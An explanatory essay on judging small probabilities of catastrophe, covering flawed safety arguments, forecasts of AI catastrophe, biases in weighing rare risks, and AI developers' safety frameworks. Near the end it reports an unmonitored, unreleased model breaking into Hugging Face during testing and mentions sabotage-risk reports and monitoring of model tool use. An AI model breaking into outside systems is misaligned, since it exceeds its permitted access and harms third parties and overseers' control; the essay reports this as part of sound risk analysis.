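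Some physicists were much more confident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a major analysis of the black-hole risk, cited probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. No track record could support such confidence in an argument. Even someone who had checked one argument every second since the Big Bang and found no flaws could conclude only that the rate of flawed arguments was below about 10^-17.

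Mangano and Steven Giddings gave no probability in their written analysis, which is more persuasive because its later arguments apply even if the earlier ones fail. They argue that any black holes would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, the black holes should still keep an electric charge, so matter would have stopped those made by cosmic rays. If that is also wrong, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

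In the one-in-a-million example, a second argument with its own 1% chance of a flaw would cut the total chance of catastrophe from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500,000, if the two arguments fail independently. If one flaw in ten affects both, perhaps because they use the same data, the total falls only to about 1 in 85,000.

### Is the last term only a guess?

Ord and colleagues concede that people have "very little idea" what value to give P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In the example, changing it from one in a million to 50% raises the total chance of catastrophe from one in a million to 1 in 200. The formula therefore shows that the original figure depends on a second judgment, which the report left out, but it doesn't turn a bad estimate into a good one.

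Estimating the chance of catastrophe if a safety argument is wrong need not be arbitrary, because people can draw on whatever else they know. If a proof that a dropped pencil cannot destroy the world contains a mistake, the pencil is still harmless, since nobody can describe how it would do any damage. But the 737 MAX had a known way to crash, and its safety estimate relied on pilots to prevent it, so an error about pilots meant that crashes were much more likely than estimated. The chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong should be high when there is a known danger and the argument relies on one doubtful assumption to rule out disaster.

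Another objection, that a flaw could just as well mean the risk is lower than claimed, holds for an estimate of 30% but not for one in a billion, which can fall by almost nothing but rise a great deal. Ord and colleagues also consider the possibility that their own argument is wrong. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a claim of one in a billion is correct, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, the average is still about one in ten million, 100 times the claim.

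*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities more generally. Risk managers often have to extract contested figures from experts' qualitative judgments, and the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had no large statistical trials to rely on. Doing nothing is also a choice, so a decision-maker can't avoid choosing by refusing to estimate. This is a good reason to use a rough number when there is no better one, but not to treat 0.3% as meaningfully different from 0.2%.

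### The wording of the question

Estimates of a rare event's probability can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

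The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which change affected the answers more. It also doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth. People who think in percentages may regard 1% as the smallest sensible answer, while a list of very rare events may lead people to give lower answers. Experts have usually thought about their figures beforehand, and their answers may shift less, but the comparison included only members of the public.

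Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend checking forecasts for logical inconsistencies, such as judging a war in the next three years less likely than a war in one of those years. They also recommend giving forecasters practice with probabilities below 1% and breaking a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. For example, forecasters can estimate the chance of a crisis, and then the chance that a crisis leads to war. These probabilities are in a more familiar range, but an error in any of them carries through to the result.

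### Why scores barely help

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy with the Brier score. If *f* is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, the score in the version that Karger and colleagues use is 2(1 − *f*)², where 0 is best and 2 is worst. They prefer the logarithmic score, ln(*f*), for rare catastrophes. Its best value is also 0, but it has no lower limit, so a forecaster who calls an event impossible can never recover if it happens. For one forecaster who says 0.1% and another who says 1%, the scores are:

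| Score | Outcome | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Nothing happens | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| Brier | The event happens | 1.996 | 1.960 |
| Logarithmic | Nothing happens | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Logarithmic | The event happens | −6.9 | −4.6 |

Suppose one forecaster assigns a probability of 1% and another assigns 0.1% to each of 100 unrelated events. Each event has a true probability of 1%, and one happens. The first forecaster gets the better total Brier score, but the lead is only about as large as the gain from raising a single forecast from 60% to 61% for an event that then happens. Under the logarithmic score, the lead is about as large as the gain from raising that single forecast from 20% to 82%.

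A better scoring rule still can't make up for a lack of events. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better under both rules. Nobody will ever have 100 comparable questions about a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity.

Some researchers would penalize forecasters more for underestimating the chance of a catastrophe than for overestimating it, because underestimating is much worse. Karger and colleagues would rather keep the forecasts unbiased and leave the extra caution to policymakers. Their approach is better for a release decision, because otherwise engineers, managers and regulators might each add a margin of safety without knowing that the others had done the same.

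### What forecasters say about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts. They spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity, and neither side moved much. The table compares the median forecasts of an AI catastrophe that Rose Hadshar reported with the institute to two sets from 2026:

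| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts in each field, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defined a catastrophe for its 2026 expert panel as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. That is more than 800 million deaths in a population of about eight billion, so the 0.3% excludes an attack that kills ten million. It also covers every AI system from every developer, not just the release of one model. If 60 releases before 2030 shared the risk equally, each would carry a risk of 0.005%.

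Estimates are very different when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks if developers and governments carried on as usual. Individual estimates can also be far from the median. In September a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

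The superforecasters and experts of 2022 differed by a factor of 35 over the risk by 2030, and their track records have not settled which group was right. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. That is a reason to doubt forecasts of low risk that assume slow progress, but predicting what AI can do is a different skill from predicting whether it will kill people.

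### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a probability with its reasons, and the dashboard reports the median. The medians for an AI catastrophe are higher than the human experts' forecasts for every date in the table. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

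The case for considering the AI models' estimates is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's ForecastBench test in July. According to Epoch AI, the test uses questions from prediction markets and public databases. These questions are resolved fairly soon, so the result is good evidence that the models can forecast ordinary events. Like a human track record, though, it doesn't show whether they can forecast rare catastrophes. The four models' estimates also aren't four independent opinions, because the models learn from much of the same text and can look up what human experts have said.

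The dashboard puts the risk at 0.01% over the next 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, so the average yearly risk after the first year would have to be about 14 times higher. The two figures are consistent if AI is about to become much more dangerous. But no one could use a record of past forecasts to distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%, so the short-term figure doesn't offer much reassurance to a company deciding whether to release a model this year.

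### Deciding without a trustworthy number

A decision-maker who doesn't trust any single figure can start with a range. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for AI that sorts risks into broad bands and records the assumptions behind each. If the whole range falls on one side of the break-even probability, the exact figure doesn't matter. If the range includes the break-even probability, the decision-maker should use the arithmetic mean of the estimates. For example, someone who thinks the superforecasters and experts of 2022 are equally likely to be right about 2030 should use 0.18%, the mean of their estimates of 0.01% and 0.35%. The geometric mean, about 0.06%, would understate the expected harm by two thirds.

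Setting an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe takes less knowledge than estimating it, because a catastrophe can't be more likely than any one of the steps it requires. If every route to a disaster goes through the theft of a particular file, and the yearly chance of theft is at most 1 in 1,000, then the yearly chance of disaster is also at most 1 in 1,000, even if nobody knows how likely the later steps are. The bound fails if there is another route, so reviewers should spend most of their effort looking for one.

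Organizations can also track precursors, which are smaller or earlier events that should happen more often than the catastrophe. Suppose a risk model predicts one minor accident per decade and one disaster per 10,000 years. If five minor accidents happen in the first decade, the model is probably wrong, because if it were right, the chance of five or more would be 0.4%. Its figure for disasters is then unreliable too. Few minor accidents would be weaker evidence that the figure is right, because a disaster may have different causes.

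For AI, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance by 2050 of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Some forecasters expected such events to prompt protective measures before anything much worse happened.

Changes in an AI model's abilities can also serve as precursors. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Even if both figures are too high or too low, a developer can test for such abilities and tighten safeguards when they appear.

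Finally, a sensitivity test shows which assumption would have to be wrong to change the decision. Suppose a product has a break-even probability of 0.2%, and its safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the report is flawed, the overall risk reaches break-even only if a flaw would mean at least a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, that threshold falls to 2%. Reviewers who can't say whether a flaw would mean a 0.1% or a 1% chance of catastrophe may still agree that the chance is below 20%. If they can't agree that it is below 2%, a second team should look for flaws in the report's argument before the product is released.

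## How do people and organizations misjudge small probabilities?

A review board that receives a sound estimate of a 0.5% chance of disaster can still give it too much weight or too little. Psychologists have found both errors, sometimes in the same experiment. Which error people make depends partly on whether they read about the risk or learned about it from experience.

### Risks that people read about

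Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money, and worked out what each gamble was worth to each student. The median student valued a 1% chance of winning $200 at $10, although its average payoff is only $2. To describe such choices, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the stated probability and *w*(*p*) is its decision weight, meaning how much it influences the choice. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. The median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.61, or about 0.060, and the bottom is about 1.09, so the weight is about 5.5%. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

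| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 10% | 19% | 17% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.035% |

A decision weight is not a belief. The students knew that 1% meant 1%, but they chose as if it were larger.

The bottom rows extrapolate well beyond the evidence. No gamble in the experiment had a probability below 1%, and Tversky and Kahneman say only that the formula fits reasonably well between 5% and 95%. Even at 1%, the answers were not a consistent multiple of the average loss. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $200 about as bad as losing $3 for certain, which is 1.5 times the average loss, and a 1% chance of losing $400 about as bad as losing $14 for certain, which is 3.5 times the average loss.

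The formula also mispredicts how people respond to very rare losses. It exaggerates a 1% chance of a loss fourfold and a 1 in 100,000 chance 35-fold, and the factor keeps growing as the probability falls. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, show that people who followed such a formula would insure fully against any sufficiently rare loss, even at a bad price. In practice, people often don't buy such insurance. Tversky and Kahneman themselves noted that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

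### Risks that people learn from experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between gambles for real money. Half the students read the odds. The other half could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each one paid, then chose one for a final draw that counted.

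In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned from experience by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience makes people underweight rare events.

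Much of this comes from stopping too soon. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%, and a 99.3% chance of never seeing one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. On average, 78% of the students who pressed the buttons saw the rare outcome at a lower rate than its true probability.

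*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined 80 data sets with more than 6,000 participants and found a smaller gap than earlier research had. The average was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when participants chose between a safe option and a risky one, which is closer to the choice between holding a product back and releasing it. For those choices, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when participants had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability predicted.

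Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A doctor who vaccinates 500 children a year would expect to see one case in 28 years. Engineers who have watched dozens of successful releases are in the doctor's position, and outsiders who have only read the risk estimate are in the parent's.

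### Treating a small risk as zero

Some people ignore a small probability even when they have just read it. In laboratory experiments that Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation is that people refuse to protect themselves against a loss when its probability is below some personal cutoff. Another is that each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so a large loss seems less bad than its size suggests. Theil later reexamined the experiment with different ways of stating the probability and got contrasting results, so the preference may depend on the wording.

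The evidence for a cutoff became stronger when researchers looked at individual answers. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at the lowest probability, 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the insurance was worth. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same split in an experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities. Averaging hides this disagreement, so a board split in this way can appear to have a moderate view of the risk when it doesn't.

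Ignoring small risks is often reasonable in private life. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985) that people have "a finite reservoir of concern" and could not function if they worried about every remote threat. A company with a safety department has much less excuse for ignoring small risks. Yet before a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies considered such an accident too unlikely to think about, according to Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues in *High Stakes Decision Making* (2002).

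### One in 1,000 or one in 100,000

A risk of 1 in 1,000 is 100 times as large as a risk of 1 in 100,000, but many people treat both as just "small". *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) reports experiments about accidents at chemical plants, in which people needed fairly rich comparisons with other risks before they could judge which plant was safer.

Strong emotion can also make people less sensitive to differences between small probabilities. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown et al., 2010) describes an experiment in which law students said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in a million for others. Students offered more to remove the larger risk when the researchers described the cancer in neutral terms, but about the same for either risk when the description was gruesome.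 A frightening account of a catastrophe could therefore lead a board to give little weight to a tenfold reduction in its probability.

Some decision-makers don't consider the probability at all. Kunreuther and colleagues cite a study in which only 22% of participants asked for probabilities when judging risky business decisions. When the researchers gave another group precise probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned them while thinking aloud. Analysts who report a small probability may also face disbelief. In the experiments in *Low Probability, Low Credibility* (Neto, 2023), people, including experts, found lower probability estimates less credible.

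### Words instead of numbers

Organizations often replace a small number with a phrase such as "very unlikely", which readers can interpret very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, tries to prevent misreadings by defining its probability terms. For example, "very unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 10%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what the panel's sentences meant. Readers tended to give answers closer to 50% than the panel intended, and many put "very unlikely" above 10%. Printing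 the numerical range beside the words brought their answers closer to the panel's definitions.

Giving people numbers reduces the error for rarer events too, but doesn't remove it. In 2004 Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry told patients taking cholesterol drugs about possible side effects. Patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare" put its likelihood at 18% on average. Those who read the figure of 0.04% put it at 2.1%, which was still about 50 times too high.

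Even a phrase defined by a numerical range may be too broad for catastrophes. A range of 0 to 10% includes both 1 in 11 and one in a billion, so a board cannot use it to judge whether a risk is above or below a break-even probability of 0.2%. AI developers' ratings of "low" and "very low" risk have the same problem if no number accompanies them.

### Getting used to danger

Organizations can also come to underestimate a risk after a run of successes. Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for NASA's acceptance of damaged seals on the Space Shuttle. She argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers were mostly following the agency's rules. When engineers found unexpected damage, they analyzed it, judged the risk acceptable and recommended flying. That judgment became a precedent, so slightly worse damage on a later flight looked like a small departure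 from normal. Nobody had to approve the whole change at once, and senior managers received summaries that left out many of the engineers' doubts.

Vaughan's account rests on detailed records, but it concerns one disaster. Other organizations may gradually accept more risk in the same way for years without an accident, and researchers rarely study those organizations. Her work therefore explains how a careful organization can come to accept a serious danger, but not how often that happens.

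A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and then feel safer. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, Harvard Business Review, 2011) describes an experiment in which business students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped a safety check to save time. In one version the spacecraft worked, and in another only the position of the sun kept a flaw from ruining the mission. Participants rated the manager about equally well in both.

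Surviving a near miss is a reason for some comfort, but people err if they overlook what it revealed about how often the hazard occurs. Suppose engineers believe that seals suffer damage on 1 flight in 1,000, and think it equally likely that such damage destroys 1 vehicle in 5 or 1 in 100. The risk per flight is then about 1 in 9,500. Four of the next 20 flights return with damaged seals. Because all four survived, the estimated chance that damage is fatal falls from 10.5% to 6.7%. But damage now seems to occur on about 1 flight in 5, so the estimated risk per flight rises to about 1 in 75.

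How people describe a near miss can change what they do next. According to an abstract that Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who see near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate later dangers and take more risks. People who write incident reports encourage that view when they write "the backup worked as designed" rather than "a single part stood between us and a crash."

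### Deadlines and other people's losses

Schedule pressure is hard to resist because people can see the time lost to a delay but not the catastrophe it may have prevented. Suppose another month of work would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.25%. A manager who releases on time still has a 99.5% chance of looking right, while one who waits loses a month and almost certainly can't point to anything the delay prevented. The stress of a deadline may also affect attention. Kunreuther and colleagues report that people under stress concentrate on fewer pieces of information, although it is unclear whether this always makes their decisions worse.

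A decision-maker can also estimate a risk correctly and still take too much of it, because other people would suffer the harm. Suppose a company would earn $100 million from a release that has a 0.5% chance of causing $50 billion of damage to outsiders. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, its expected loss is $10 million, so it gains $90 million on average from the release. If we include the outsiders' losses, the release has an expected net loss of $150 million.

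Berger and colleagues use the term "external risk neglect" for disregarding risks that fall on others. Their example is towns around St. Louis that build levees to protect themselves and push floodwater onto their neighbors. The choice is rational for the town or company making it, so training in probability would not change it. Liability and regulation could, but both are difficult to apply to a small increase in risk, which is hard to detect and to trace to one source. Incentives also affect behavior inside organizations, where employees may hide bad news to win credit or avoid blame.

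### From students to review boards

Most of the findings on probability weighting and decisions from experience come from people choosing between gambles, often students playing for small sums. Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and their rarest had a probability of 2.5%. These experiments are a poor basis for predicting how a nuclear regulator will respond to a probability of one in a million. A review board also differs from the participants in having written analyses, time to discuss them and experienced members.

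Professional training does little to protect against these misjudgments. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a pair of investment choices, and 53% chose inconsistently in a way that fits the weighting theory. In a similar test with football bets, 46% of Stanford students did the same.

Experts in technical fields can also be badly overconfident. The 1985 review by Slovic and his coauthors describes a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. In another study, people rated the completeness of a diagram of reasons a car might not start. They gave similar ratings when the researchers had removed half of the causes, and professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience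 did little better. Failing to notice missing causes matters greatly in risk assessments, as the Fukushima tsunami showed.

Kunreuther and colleagues believe that most lessons about individuals also apply to companies and governments, but they did not test this. The near-miss findings are a better guide to review boards than the gambling experiments, because NASA staff and contractors took part and judged a decision like the ones they make at work. But they judged a fictional manager, and did so alone, without having to defend their views to a board.

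### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-tested way to make people take a small risk seriously is to state it over a longer period. A 1% yearly chance of a flood is a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments with real money in which people who saw the cumulative figure paid for protection more often. The effect did not fade when people made repeated decisions and saw the result of each. But they became less sensitive to the size of the probability when the period was longer. The method makes people more cautious, which is useful only if they were not already cautious enough. A board should see the figures for one release and for the whole planned series, so that nobody can choose the more convenient one.

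In a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down the reasons. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested it in 2010 on students who were assessing a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered the students' confidence more than listing pros and cons or criticizing the plan in the usual way. The experiment did not show that the students predicted real failures any better. A premortem takes an hour or two, so this evidence is enough to justify doing one, but a board shouldn't treat it as proof that a team has found the important dangers.

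*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives stronger support for independent review. It reports a large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors check their work. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Inspectors could catch a false report by measuring the pollution again, but nobody can check a one-in-a-million probability that way. The result supports having someone other than the company under review choose and pay the reviewers, but it doesn't show that independent reviewers can estimate tiny risks accurately.

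An organization can also set a limit before it knows which product or deadline the limit will affect. In experiments, William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin (1997) found that managers were more willing to abandon a failing product if a stopping rule had been set in advance or if the decision was given to someone new. Those managers were risking money on products that were visibly failing, whereas a product with a small chance of catastrophe usually looks fine until it fails. A limit is useless if the people it restricts can waive it, as they did with the launch constraint on Challenger's boosters. The power to waive it should belong to someone who gains nothing from the release.

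## What remaining risk do AI safety frameworks and laws allow?

AI developers set limits before they know which model the limits will affect. Since 2023, several have published safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then apply. The frameworks from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all rely on capability thresholds and leave the judgment about the remaining risk to people inside the company. None of them gives the highest probability of catastrophe at which the company would still release a model.

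### From a threat to a decision

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the steps in the most detail. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they are roughly as follows:

1. Staff and outside experts describe how people with low or medium resources could use a model to build or use such a weapon.
2. They define the least ability a model would need to make this much more dangerous, which Google calls a critical capability level. A model reaches it if its help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
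3. Engineers test the model, giving it the extra tools and computing power that outsiders might give it. An alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level, should warn them if the model could reach that level before the next full assessment.
4. If the model reaches the level, Google adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, from theft. Others make misuse harder, for example by training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts or verifying users.
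5. Testers try to get around the safeguards, and staff write a safety case for why the residual risk is acceptable.
6. An internal governance body accepts or rejects that case before the public release.

A model that stays below every level counts as acceptable without steps 4 to 6. In April 2026 Google added a lower set of levels, with lighter requirements, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe".

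Step 5 could include a probability estimate. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and 1 in 10,000 would succeed without AI, compared with 1 in 1,000 using a model without safeguards. The model then adds 100 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.09 successful attacks a year, or roughly a 9% yearly chance of one. If safeguards stop 19 out of 20 people from getting that help, the added risk falls to about 0.45% a year. A company with a yearly limit of 1% could release the model, while one with a limit of 0.1% would have to improve the safeguards first.

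Google lists most of the inputs to this calculation. Its reviewers may consider how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is, how bad it would be, how many people will have access and how often people have tried such attacks before. But Google doesn't require anyone to combine these into a probability, and it doesn't say what probability would be too high. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

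In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. But it describes its limits as tiers of model ability and doesn't give a probability for any of them.

### Why the limits are about abilities

A capability threshold depends on something a company can test before release, such as whether a model helps a biology student follow a laboratory protocol. The calculation above relied on guesses about how many attackers would use such help to kill people, which a company can't observe, and about their chance of success.

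The drawback of capability thresholds is that the same ability can pose very different risks depending on who can use the model. A model available only to 50 vetted scientists may score the same on every test as one that anybody can download. Companies address this in later steps by matching safeguards to the planned release, so the threshold only determines whether those steps happen. This makes the threshold more like the FAA's severity classes than its one-in-a-billion limit. A wrong classification at the start can mean that nobody does the stricter analysis, as happened with MCAS.

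The risk a framework allows also depends heavily on what the company compares its model with. For its threshold on known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only outcomes that nobody could cause today using existing tools other than general-purpose AI.

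These baselines are sensible because they stay fixed when competitors release better models. If each company compared its new model with its rivals' latest model, a series of small improvements could take the industry from harmless to extremely dangerous without any one model crossing a threshold. Ten releases that each made an attack 30% more likely to succeed would together make it almost 14 times more likely.

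### Thresholds that are hard to measure

Some thresholds have proved difficult to apply. Since April 2026, Anthropic has twice revised its definition of one that concerns AI systems that could automate AI research. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is the probable cause. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold in a year at double the pace, because it would multiply by nine twice.

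Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI sped up research but other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This is because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research without triggering this second test.

Developers may also lack enough evidence to show that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models this capable. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold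 because it could not show otherwise. This is the right way to handle doubt, since adding an unnecessary safeguard usually does much less harm than leaving out a necessary one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy since 2023, has two levels. A "High" model needs safeguards before the company deploys it, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. In 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

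On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical and began monitoring all use of the model with tools, which takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models OpenAI meant to deploy, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September.

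Around the same time, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that matches safeguards to a model's abilities fails when the company misjudges those abilities. The breach also happened before any release decision. Google requires a review of safeguards against the misuse of weapons or cyber abilities only before outside release, but it does require a review before risky internal uses of models that might escape human control or speed up AI research.

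OpenAI said in August that it would change its Preparedness Framework. In September it proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in ways that make AI harder to analyze than aircraft or reactors.

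### What counts as acceptable

Once the safeguards are in place, somebody has to decide whether the residual risk is low enough. The companies describe that test as follows:

| Framework | Condition for going ahead | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google, April 2026 | Safeguards have brought the risk "to an acceptable level" | "The appropriate governance function" |
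| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Residual risk "falls within acceptable levels", with safety margins | Company leaders, advised by the same group |
| Meta, version 2 | Risk reduced "to that of a moderate or lower model" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

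Google's and OpenAI's conditions are close to circular, since a company may accept a risk if the risk is acceptable. Suppose Google's reviewers believed a model had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. They couldn't tell from the framework whether to approve it, and an outsider who learned of the estimate couldn't show that approval broke the rules. Investigators could at least see how far the 737 MAX estimate exceeded the FAA's numerical guideline.

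Meta's condition is the most definite of the five. A moderate model is one that "could not substantially contribute" to any of Meta's threat scenarios. A strict reading would allow almost no catastrophic risk from those scenarios, but in practice the limit depends on the word "substantially", which Meta leaves its reviewers to interpret. Meta promises to protect a Critical model's weights with tighter access controls only as far as these are technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which is less than Britain's ALARP duty requires.

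Google similarly says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends security against criminals and insiders but thinks stronger protection is probably not worth slowing innovation. This resembles ALARP, but Google doesn't say how far a safeguard's drawbacks must outweigh its benefits before the company may reject it.

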